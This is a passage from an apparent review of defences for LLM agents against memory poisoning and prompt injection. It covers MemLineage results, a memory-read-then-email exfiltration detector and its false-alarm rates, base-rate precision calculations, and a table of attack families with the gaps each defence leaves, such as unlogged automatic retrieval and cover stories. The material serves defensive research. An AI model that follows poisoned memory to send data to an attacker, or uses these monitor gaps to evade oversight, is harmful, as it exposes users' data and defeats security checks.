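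The main tests of MemLineage used a scripted agent in place of a real model. With no defence, all three types of memory attack succeeded. Signatures alone stopped one type, and MemLineage stopped all three. Six AgentDojo banking cases used a real model. In these, the agent was made vulnerable so that every attack would succeed without a defence, and MemLineage stopped them all. These results are good evidence that MemLineage works as designed. Ouyang and Hou left testing against attackers who probe the system and adjust to it for future work.

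### False alarms when attacks are rare

Some monitors look for a telltale sequence of actions. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied the simplest such sequence, in which an agent reads from its memory and then sends an email. If the attacker's address is stored only in memory and the agent has to call a tool to read it, a successful theft must follow this sequence. All 289 successful attacks that Leong examined followed it.

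The paper first appeared in June 2026, and an earlier version recommended the sequence as a first-stage filter. Leong has since withdrawn that recommendation because agents also read memory and then send mail in ordinary work, such as when an assistant looks up a deadline and emails it to a colleague. In 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, the detector raised a false alarm 24.7% of the time when reading memory was optional and 57.6% when the task required it.

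These percentages understate the problem because most sessions are harmless. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sessions contain an attack and the lower false-alarm rate applies.

| Sessions | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 98% | 98 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 24.7% | 2,445 |

The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

$$\frac{98}{98 + 2445} \approx 3.85\%$$

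or about 25 false alarms for every real attack. To get the precision up to about half, the detector would have to flag only 1% of harmless sessions.

Leong tried flagging only emails to outside addresses. In sessions where the user had a legitimate reason to write to a client, vendor or auditor, the combined rule still flagged 45% of the emails. The detector also misses the sequence when the harness loads memories into the context automatically, because the log shows no memory call. A company could fix that by logging automatic retrieval too, but the false alarms would remain.

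Better detectors also lose precision when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that one trained input filter has a precision of 89% when 10% of inputs are attacks, 43% when 1% are, and 7% when 0.1% are. DriftNet's own results on attacked and ordinary harmless runs would give it a precision of about 40% if 1% of runs were attacked. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that AlignmentCheck's precision on AgentDojo would be 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and under 10% with Llama 3.3, even if 2% of sessions were attacked.

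Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 published evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Nobody knows the true share for a typical company, but it is probably far lower, so detectors will tend to be less precise in use than in these tests. A detector with 40% precision may still be useful if an alarm only makes the assistant ask the employee before it sends a report. It is much less useful if every alarm stops the employee's work or goes to a security analyst.

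### The best-supported defence for each family

The defences in this table have the strongest evidence for each family, which in some cases is still weak.

| Family | Best-supported defence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Training on the instruction hierarchy, with each user's permissions checked in ordinary code | Attackers who adapt can still find wording that works |
| Retrieval poisoning | Separating control from data, with a filter for crude attacks | False facts that change an answer but not an action |
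| Tool-output manipulation | Separating control from data, with information-flow labels | Malicious tool descriptions, and tasks whose next step depends on outside text |
| Dormant triggers | For memory, tracing each entry's ancestry as MemLineage does | Little testing with real models, and no protection against triggers in a model's weights |
| Trajectory steering | A monitor that follows the whole run, such as ShadowMem | Cover stories that nothing in the run contradicts |
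| Semantic drift | Repeating the user's request, and recording the source of stored policies and facts | Biased content without instructions, and no test against attackers who adapt |
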